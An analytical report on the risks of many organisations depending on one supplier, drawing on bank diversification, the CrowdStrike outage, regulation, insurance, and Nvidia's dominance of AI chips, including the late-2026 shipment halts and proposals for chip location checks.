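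A uniform sector can be the right choice. If B cost $8 million a year more than A, switching would cost the group more than it saved, and all ten firms should run A. Freedom to Tinker likewise acknowledged that the benefits of compatible software might outweigh the risks. Its argument also fits software better than hardware in one respect, because popularity attracts attackers to a program but does not cause logic errors in a chip.

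### Reserves that everyone hopes to borrow

Firms can also share reserves. Suppose each of the ten firms needs 100 machines and owns 110. If one firm loses all its machines, the other nine can lend it 90. This is cheap, and it works well as long as the firms fail separately. But if a fault stops a quarter of the machines in every firm, each has about 82 left, so none can lend any.

France could import electricity during its corrosion repairs because its neighbours ran different kinds of power stations. Airlines with geared turbofan engines had more trouble finding replacements because they were all looking for the same older aircraft and spare engines at the same time. A firm that plans to borrow capacity should therefore find out what equipment the lender runs.

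### Banks that spread their risk the same way

Even a firm that diversifies carefully can add to the risk of a joint failure. Suppose banks make two kinds of loan, to farms and to property developers. In any year, each kind has a 10% chance of losing a tenth of its value and a 1% chance of losing a fifth, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 6% of the value of its loans.

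A bank that lends only to farms fails in 11% of years. If it splits its lending evenly between farms and another kind of borrower, a loss of a tenth on one kind of loan is only 5% of its total lending, and it survives. It fails only if one kind loses a fifth or both lose a tenth, which happens in 2.99% of years. But if a second bank makes the same sensible choice, the two always fail together.

| Loans available | What the two banks hold | Each bank fails | Both fail together |
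|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds | One kind each | 11% | 1.2% |
| Two kinds | Both hold half of each | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Four kinds | Two different kinds each | 3.0% | 0.09% |
| Four kinds | Both hold a quarter of each | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows in a model that diversification lowers each bank's risk of failure but makes systemic crises more likely. If banks failing together costs more than the same banks failing separately, full diversification is no longer best for society. Wagner extends the argument to banks that insure one another, which resemble the ten firms that lend one another machines.

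Beale, Rand and colleagues reached a similar result for banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). Each bank is safest when it spreads its money over all the available assets, so the banks end up with similar holdings. A regulator that mainly wants to avoid many banks failing at once would prefer them to diversify in different ways, as in the third row of the table.

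The size of the effect depends on how bad a joint failure is. With two kinds of loan, the banks should specialise only if losing both banks is more than 11 times as bad as losing one. With four kinds, holding different pairs is better if losing both banks is more than about four times as bad. Banking crises may well be that bad, but these thresholds come from models and change with the assumptions.

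A hospital's equipment, unlike a bank, can fail in part. Suppose every hospital in a region splits its equipment evenly between two makers. If one maker's machines stop, all the hospitals run at half capacity and none can help another. If half the hospitals had bought only from one maker and half only from the other, half would close and the rest would run normally. The region loses the same number of machines either way, but half-working hospitals can each put their emergencies first. A second supplier therefore makes sense for each buyer, unless both suppliers depend on the same underlying layer.

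### The monoculture debate

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made a similar argument about Windows, warning that Microsoft's dominance exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks. Its seven authors were security specialists, but the trade association that published it had supported the antitrust case against Microsoft.

Daniel Geer mainly feared what he called "cascade failure", in which every infected computer infects others. Suppose each infected computer tries to infect 1.5 others on average before someone cleans it. If 90% of computers have the same flaw, each infected computer infects 1.35 others on average, and the outbreak grows. If only 60% have the flaw, it infects 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. Diversity can therefore protect even computers that have the flaw.

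One reply was that diversity gives defenders more flaws to watch for. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that staff who run two operating systems must track the weaknesses of both. Dave Aucsmith, a Microsoft security executive who debated Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), noted that airlines standardise their aircraft to save money even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet.

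The security expert Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, found three flaws in its reasoning. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and defences, which is partly why the Storm worm hit at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought the report had understated the cost of diversity, and that running two systems is little better than running one. One system set up by experts can be safer than two set up by people who know each less well. Schneier still considered uniform systems dangerous, but he thought protecting the existing ones mattered more.

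Another reply was that uniform systems are easier to maintain. In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and a workshop of outside experts examined the risk. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports that the workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead. Its members believed that most attacks exploited badly configured machines, and that experts could get one standard configuration right. They also assumed that uniform machines are easier to patch. But they warned that attackers would then turn to flaws in the shared software, and they recommended tools that randomly vary how each copy runs.

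Geer later acknowledged in ACM Queue that there are advantages to having all computers alike and to having them all different. The security objections to diversity are somewhat weaker for hardware faults. A second system can give an intruder another way in, since someone who gets into one computer may be able to reach the others on its network, but a logic error in one maker's chip does not spread to another's. For the same reason, hardware doesn't benefit from the way diversity can stop an outbreak.

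According to a column in Communications of the ACM, ordinary computer systems probably don't differ enough for diversity to help, because their developers often overlook the same cases, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Its second objection is that different systems often work badly together, which can make a network less reliable.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, stopped computers in many sectors within hours. The update contained new rules for Falcon, a program that large organisations use to detect intruders. The rules referred to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. Falcon starts along with Windows, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

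Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. But they belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations. A product that runs on a small share of computers can therefore still be a systemic risk if important organisations depend on it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers could not download a fix. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete one file, often after finding an encryption key. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours of work. All the affected organisations needed their technicians on the same day. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

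The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. That figure comes from a model and leaves out smaller companies, most public services and the rest of the world, so the total loss was probably much higher. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million after cancelling some 7,000 flights over five days.

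Careful customers had little protection because the settings that let them delay new versions of Falcon on their most important computers did not apply to this kind of update. CrowdStrike also sent the update to all its customers at once, a practice it later changed. Macs, Linux computers and Windows computers with a rival's security program kept working, so an organisation with a mixture lost the use of only some of its computers. Preparation also helped American Airlines, which received the same update but was flying almost normally a day later.

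### Rules for suppliers to banks

Finance has some of the most developed rules for suppliers that many firms share. Under British law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise its services to financial firms. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), the rules took effect in January 2025 but bind only designated companies. The Treasury did not designate any until July 2026.

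The July list consisted of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for their cloud services. The Treasury added five suppliers of financial software, data and payment services on 17 November and expects the total to remain small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Supervision covers only certain services, and banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

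None of the nine is on the list for selling hardware, and CrowdStrike is not on it either. The rules apply to hardware indirectly, because a designated company must manage the risks in its supply chain, which for a cloud company includes its servers and chips. It must also test how its services would cope with disruption, practise its response and report serious incidents. The company pays for this work and may pass the cost on to its customers.

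The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms in the EU to assess whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. It allows them to use several suppliers but does not require it. In November 2025, European supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers, which names 19 companies, including cloud providers, data centre operators and telecoms firms.

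DORA comes closer to regulating hardware than the British rules do. Its definition of technology services includes hardware rented as a service and technical support that a hardware maker provides through firmware updates. A server maker whose firmware runs in many banks could therefore in principle become a critical supplier. But the first list of critical suppliers included no chip maker. The supervisors also mostly issue recommendations, so they cannot order a bank's cloud provider to buy a second make of chip.

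Both regimes are also better at catching outages than wrong answers. Shelby points out that rules about tolerable downtime can miss an AI system that keeps responding while its answers get worse. They could also miss chips that corrupt data without crashing.

### What insurers will not cover

Joint failure matters to insurers because they pay for many customers' losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, they average $10 million a year, and $20 million in premiums will almost always cover them. If one fault can hit every customer together, it costs $1 billion, or 50 years of premiums. Insurers call this accumulation risk and limit it with payment limits, waiting periods before cover starts, and exclusions.

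Customers recover only part of a large shared loss. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Whether a policy covers losses from a flawed chip depends on its wording.

Insurers of AI face the same problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a defect at one could lead to claims from a large share of customers. They advise insurers to exclude losses from these failures for now, because nobody can yet insure them. They also note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction and grounded aircraft. For the largest AI risks, they propose special institutions, including government guarantees. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has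 an interest in a larger market, but the advice to exclude some losses runs against that interest.

Insurance could also correct the externality. An insurer that covered all ten firms in the example would have to pay $2.8 billion if product A failed, so it would have a reason to charge less to a firm that chose B. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track their exposure to each AI provider and account for accumulation in their prices. But an insurer that covers only one of the ten firms has no reason to offer that discount for the sake of the other nine.

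### Compulsory reserves and second sources

Governments sometimes require reserves of a good when a shortage would hurt the whole economy. International Energy Agency members that are net oil importers must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. For a country with net imports of a million barrels a day, that is about $8 billion of oil at $90 a barrel, which at 4% interest costs over $300 million a year before storage. Stockpiling works for oil because a stored barrel is as good as any other, but a spare chip can't reliably replace a failed one that has the same design flaw.

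Second-source requirements for hardware usually apply only where the government is the buyer. US law makes it policy to keep at least two families of rockets available for national security satellites, so that a fault in one does not stop all launches. In April 2025 the US Space Force divided 54 planned missions among three companies.

| Company | Missions | Expected value | Average per mission |
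|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $0.21 billion |
| United Launch Alliance | 19 | $5.4 billion | $0.28 billion |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | $0.34 billion |

At SpaceX's average price, all 54 missions would have cost about $11.4 billion instead of $13.7 billion, so the additional suppliers may have raised the bill by about 20%. This estimate is rough because some missions are harder than others and SpaceX might have charged more without competitors. The arrangement remains in place in late 2026. For the F-35's engine, the Pentagon chose a single supplier instead.

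### The case against mandates

A rule requiring every company to buy from a second supplier would help in fewer cases than you might expect from the externality argument. In the earlier break-even example, the second supplier paid for itself if each supplier's chance of a long fault was above 2% a year. If an outage harms other people as much as it harms the company, the break-even falls to 1% once everyone's losses are counted. The rule wastes money below 1%, and it is unnecessary above 2% because a careful company would buy from the second supplier anyway. It helps only between 1% and 2%, and there is usually too little evidence to show whether a product is in that range.

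The regulator may also choose the wrong remedy. If every firm had to use two suppliers, most would probably choose the same two, much as the banks in Wagner's model all hold the same loans. A poor second product adds its own failures, and a small firm may run two systems worse than it would run one. Firms may also take a supplier's place on an official list as a sign of quality, which would bring that supplier even more customers.

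These objections are weaker against rules that only require firms to report information. A regulator that knows which firms depend on which products can warn a sector that its reserves all share a weakness, which individual firms usually cannot do. Collecting the data also costs far less than buying a second fleet.

A regulator could also charge firms for using the popular product, which would leave the decision to the buyers. Bank regulators already do something similar by requiring the world's most important banks to hold additional capital, in an amount that depends partly on how hard each bank would be to replace. In the example of the ten firms, a charge of $1.5 million a year on each user of A would lead exactly two firms to switch to B, which is as good a result as the group can get. But to set the right charge, the regulator would need to know the chance of a fault and the cost of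 a joint failure.

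## How exposed is AI computing to one hardware supplier?

Nvidia's chips provide about 60% of the world's AI computing power. A fault in all of them would stop a larger part of its sector than the cracks in French reactors, which put 29% of the fleet under suspicion, or the problems with geared turbofan engines, which at worst left 28% of the aircraft that use them in storage. No such fault is publicly known. Deliveries were interrupted in late 2026, but that doesn't stop the chips already in use.

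### Nvidia's share

Published estimates of Nvidia's share range from about 60% to 90%, mainly because they measure different things. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts it at about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites estimates of over 80% for GPUs used in AI, a category that excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about 60% of all AI computing power.

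Nvidia's share of sales also overstates its role, because its profit margin is 75%, about 20 percentage points higher than its closest competitor's, and Google pays only its suppliers for the TPUs it uses itself. Share of computing power is the better guide to how much computing a fault could stop.

*AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, estimates computing power by converting every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides the number of simple calculations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. A seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The method ignores differences in memory and software, and most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

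By this measure, Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The other big cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI calculated that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Outside Google, the world therefore depends on Nvidia more than the 60% average suggests. Suppose a fifth of Google's computing power comes from Nvidia chips. Google would then account for 5 of Nvidia's 60 percentage points. The rest of the world, which owns 75% of all computing power, would account for the other 55, so Nvidia's share outside Google would be about 73%.

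Nvidia's share of the accelerator market is probably higher still outside China. The OECD reports that Huawei had an estimated 28% of the Chinese market in 2025 and Nvidia 54%. Analysts have since predicted that Chinese makers will supply 90% of that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China.

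Competitors are growing quickly, but so is Nvidia. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion in the quarter that 虎嗅网's article describes. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026, up 110%. That is about 16 times AMD's figure, which also includes ordinary server processors. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, a company that helps others design their own. Around 150 firms are working on AI chips, but most are focused on running finished models rather than training them. In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia's lead as spreading from training to running models.

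Nvidia's data-centre sales are growing fastest among the customers with the fewest alternatives. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group rose 195% in a year, which implies that sales to the first rose about 70%. Smaller clouds usually can't afford to design their own chips, as large cloud companies can.

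### Who could switch, and how fast

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. The table adds what each could use instead if its Nvidia chips stopped working.

| Developer | Million H100 equivalents | Alternatives to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | AMD chips on order, and its own chip with Broadcom |
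| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google's TPUs, which it already uses for most work |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | TPUs and Trainium, on which Claude already runs |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | AMD chips and Meta's own, both in use elsewhere in the company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Nothing of comparable size |

The ranking is uncertain, since the plausible range for DeepMind alone runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. The differences in the last column are more reliable. A fault in Nvidia's chips would barely affect Google DeepMind. Anthropic already tests its models on all three kinds of chip it uses, so it could send users' requests to the other two within hours, up to the limit of their spare capacity. Moving a half-finished training run would take longer.

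Meta has done extensive tuning for AMD's chips on the models that rank posts and adverts, but its language models would need further tuning. For an operator with no such experience, the best guide is Microsoft's work with an unfamiliar accelerator in 2025, when it took about five months to make a large cluster run reliably. AI agents can shorten the programming, but they help little with faults that appear only after weeks of use.

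OpenAI's exposure is harder to judge. In October 2025 it signed a contract for six gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. The contract is large compared with the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Their exposure to a single supplier therefore depends partly on what hardware those companies buy.

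If every Nvidia chip stopped, the main obstacle for each of Nvidia's users would probably be a shortage of other chips, not software. They would all want the same surviving chips at once, and those chips are already in use. Google would control many of them. It would have to choose between its own products and its cloud customers, some of which compete with it, and nobody outside Google knows how it would choose.

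### A flaw in machines already running

A single flaw is most likely to reach all of Nvidia's chips through software, because several generations of hardware run the same programs. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a serious flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. Containers are sealed packages that cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart on a shared server. A malicious customer could have used the flaw to break out of the container and take control of the server, including other customers' data.

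Wiz estimated that more than a third of cloud environments were vulnerable. Wiz sells protection against such flaws, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But several competing clouds used the toolkit in their AI services, so splitting work between two of them might not have helped. Nvidia released a corrected version, and no attack using the flaw has become public.

Shared software has also stopped large numbers of accelerators without any flaw in Nvidia's products. On 10 June 2025 a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from their network, though the chips themselves still worked. At the worst point about a third of ChatGPT requests failed, and recovery took most of a day. Chips from a second supplier would have helped only if their servers had not received the same update.

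There is no public record of a hardware defect disabling a large share of the accelerators in use. The nearest case is a design flaw in Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of chips from late 2024, which left too many chips unusable when they were made. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the flaw was entirely the company's fault. Nvidia fixed the design before shipping the chips in large numbers, so the flaw delayed deliveries but did not stop any customer's machines.

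The lack of a fleet-wide defect so far is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Nvidia's A100 first shipped in June 2020, the Hopper generation in late 2022 and Blackwell in late 2024, for a total of about 13 product-years. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only defect rates above about 23% a year, well above the illustrative 2% break-even for a second supplier.

Most of the chips are also too new to have shown faults that take years to appear. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If 2.5 times as much capacity was added in 2026 as in 2025, only about an eighth of today's total is more than two years old. A defect like the first one in HPE's drives, which took nearly four years to appear, could be present in most of the world's accelerators without anyone having seen it.

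But a hardware flaw would probably affect only one generation of chips. Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's model gives about 15% fewer Blackwells, which is reasonably close for estimates of this kind. A Blackwell is roughly 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, so on Huang's numbers Blackwells supplied about 65% of the two generations' combined computing power. With Nvidia at 60% of the world total, a defect that stopped every Blackwell would have removed up to about 39% of the world's AI computing power. That is an upper limit because the 65% share leaves out Nvidia's older chips and those sold in China.

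The proportion changes with every new product, and Nvidia now releases one almost every year. Buyers who want the newest chip end up with a fleet of the same make and age, unless they keep some older chips in service.

### When deliveries stop

A halt in supply does damage by preventing growth. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch's Josh You found that the computing power sold per quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If we set the world's stock at the end of 2024 to 1, additions of 2 brought it to 3 by the end of 2025. If additions keep growing at that rate, they will be 5 in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027, so the stock should reach 8 at the end of 2026 and 20.5 a year later.

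If Nvidia, which supplies 60% of new capacity, delivered nothing in 2027 and no other supplier filled the gap, the stock of computing capacity would reach 13 instead of 20.5, a shortfall of 37%. The table compares this with shorter interruptions in supply and with faults in machines already in use.

| Event at the start of 2027 | Computing power missing, compared with what users expected |
|---|---|
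| Nvidia delivers nothing for three months | 13% |
| Nvidia delivers nothing for six months | 23% |
| Nvidia delivers nothing for a year | 37% |
| A fault stops half of all running Nvidia chips | 30%, at once |
| A fault stops all running Nvidia chips | 60%, at once |

If Nvidia stopped deliveries for a year, the world would still end that year with about 60% more AI computing power than it had at the start. Few users would lose a service they already had, but prices would rise and developers would have to postpone large training runs. Breakdowns would remove little capacity, since an accelerator typically lasts three to six years and most are new.

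The estimate is rough because it assumes that past growth continues into 2027 and that rivals cannot increase their output. They could probably increase it somewhat by using factory capacity that Nvidia left idle, though switching that capacity to another design takes months. The stop would affect smaller buyers first. *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier* (Whitehead, 2026) makes this point about African countries, which are only beginning to build data centres for AI.

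### Nvidia in November and December 2026

The trouble began with Nvidia's management rather than its products. In the second week of November the board started an investigation after press reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and the share price fell sharply. Huang resigned, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

Days later the US Commerce Department published an export rule, which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and it covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Cloud providers have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. The rule is meant to close routes by which Chinese firms get chips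 the US bars them from buying.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, days after its chair said that it "does not intend" to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said that the board had consulted senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security (NVIDIA). The investigation continues, and a new committee of independent directors oversees export compliance.

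Reports of halted deliveries came next, and they are less certain.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| By 13 November | Investigation, and Huang's resignation | Nvidia |
| 19 November | Licence rule takes effect | US government |
| 23 November | Huang returns | Nvidia |
| 26 November | Halt to server shipments to four South-East Asian countries | Financial Times, from three unnamed people |
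| Late November | Halt to all server shipments | Nikkei Asia, from documents, emails and unnamed people |
| By 6 December | Review of some past shipments involving Taiwan | Nvidia, in a filing |

According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), the server makers Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. When the report appeared, it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro had not commented.

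It is harder to believe that the wider halt is total. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks* relays Nikkei's account that every order must go through Nvidia's compliance review, including those that passed before the new rule. A review usually takes eight weeks or longer. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026) reports that on 6 December the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus said its server deliveries were continuing, and another, Compal, called reports of disruption untrue. Nvidia probably ordered new checks on everything and is releasing servers as they pass.

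Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about $8 billion a week, so a complete halt of eight weeks would delay about $66 billion of hardware, or more than half a quarter's sales. The effect of the South-East Asian halt on sales is harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025. That figure overstates the region's importance, because many customers use Singapore for invoices and have the chips delivered elsewhere.

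Customers could do little in three weeks. A Korean business newspaper reported on 16 November that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were speeding up work on their own chips (이 (2026), in *'AI 제국' 흔들리자… 자체칩 개발 속도 높이는 구글·아마존·MS*). Since a new chip takes years to design, the crisis can only have strengthened plans that already existed. Bitdeer, a company that rents out AI computing, blocked traffic from countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, and tightened its checks on customers. Buyers waiting for servers in the restricted countries reportedly could not even reapply for Nvidia's approval. These reports include no case of a company moving running work to other chips, and companies had no reason to, because the chips they already owned kept working.

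The episode also shows that one licence rule can affect two American suppliers at once. As reported, the rule applies to advanced AI chips in general, so a data centre in Malaysia would also need a licence to buy from AMD. A second American supplier helps against Nvidia's internal troubles but not against the rule. Hampden (2026), in *Nvidia Implications on Supply Chains*, adds that rival suppliers may also share distributors. It would therefore help a buyer to know who handles each supplier's deliveries and which government could stop them.

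### Location checks and remote shut-off

Some officials and researchers have proposed building location verification into advanced chips so that governments that restrict exports can tell where the chips end up. The main argument for this is smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Paper records stop being useful once a distributor resells a server, and export officers cannot visit every data centre. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced chips to be fitted with a way to verify their location before export.

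One way to check a chip's location uses the time a signal takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server after t seconds can be no further away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2

kilometres. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves nothing, because ordinary network delays can cause it. The check also needs a secret key inside the chip, or another machine could answer in its place.

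A remote shut-off goes further, because it lets someone other than the owner disable the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip, a version made for the Chinese market, had such features. Nvidia replied in a blog post that its chips have no back doors or shut-off switches and should not have them. It said these features would be "single points of failure" that hackers and hostile governments could use.

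The risk of common-mode faults, in which one fault disables many chips at once, is a strong argument against building a remote shut-off into chips. A command that can disable every smuggled chip can also disable every legal one if someone steals the key or its holder makes a mistake. One careless update caused the CrowdStrike outage. Owners could not remove the shut-off circuit, so any weakness in it would last as long as the hardware.

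Designers can reduce the danger but not remove it. Suppose each chip needs a new digital permit every 30 days or it stops. If every chip waits until the last day to renew, a three-day failure of the permit service stops about a tenth of the world's chips. If they renew after 15 days, the service can fail for 15 days before any chip stops. This margin doesn't protect against a mistaken order to revoke permits unless revocation also takes effect slowly, which would give smugglers more time.

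Nvidia's objection is much weaker against location checks. If a checking service that only reports locations breaks down, officials lose some information but the chips keep running. The company seems to accept the distinction. In December 2025 it described optional software that lets customers see where their chips are, and it has now made location checks mandatory for AI cloud providers outside the United States, according to TechPowerUp. The effect on reliability depends mainly on the penalty for a missed check. If Nvidia or a regulator automatically cuts off software updates or support, a fault in the checking service could hurt many honest customers at once.

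The November rule works through licences, and its reported terms do not require a shut-off inside the chip. Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by the end of 2025, but the events at Nvidia have since moved the American debate towards tighter controls. Legislators who want chips to verify their location could write into the law that a failed check alone must never stop a chip.

### What a long outage would stop

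The harm from a long outage depends first on how much work can wait. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly equally between research and serving its users, who number about a billion. A developer with that split could lose half its chips and still serve everyone by pausing research, if the surviving chips could run the same models.

If every Nvidia chip stopped, the AI sector could not serve all its users, even by halting all other work. Only 40% of the world's AI computing would remain, so if serving users takes half of the total, at least a fifth of their requests would go unanswered. The real shortfall would be larger, because a few companies own the surviving chips and much of the software runs only on Nvidia's.

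Hospitals, banks and power companies use a small part of that computing, and in principle they could get priority for what remains. But a hospital usually buys AI from a software company that rents computing from a cloud provider, possibly without either company having promised the hospital priority. The hospital can ask its supplier now for that promise in writing, and ask which chips the service could run on.

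Most essential services that use AI have another way to work. Stroke centres across England use software to read brain scans, and without it doctors would read the scans themselves, more slowly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecast since 2025 alongside its older model, which calculates the physics of the atmosphere on ordinary processors. Small models of this kind can often run on a single local machine, which protects them from a fault in a distant data centre, but not from a flaw in the chip design if that machine also has an Nvidia GPU.

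An outage of a few days would therefore probably resemble a large cloud failure, expensive and disruptive but seldom dangerous. The CrowdStrike outage hit computers that airlines and hospitals needed minute by minute, a role AI accelerators have rarely had so far. An outage of several months would be much worse. Companies that have given customer service or programming to AI would have to hire people, and security teams would lose tools that find software flaws while attackers with access to other chips kept theirs. No one has measured how much of this work people could take back, so any estimate of the financial cost would be a guess.

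Older ways of working also weaken when people stop using them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital becomes less able to work without AI while its records still show the same number of trained staff. A hospital could check by having its doctors work without the AI a few days each month and comparing the results.
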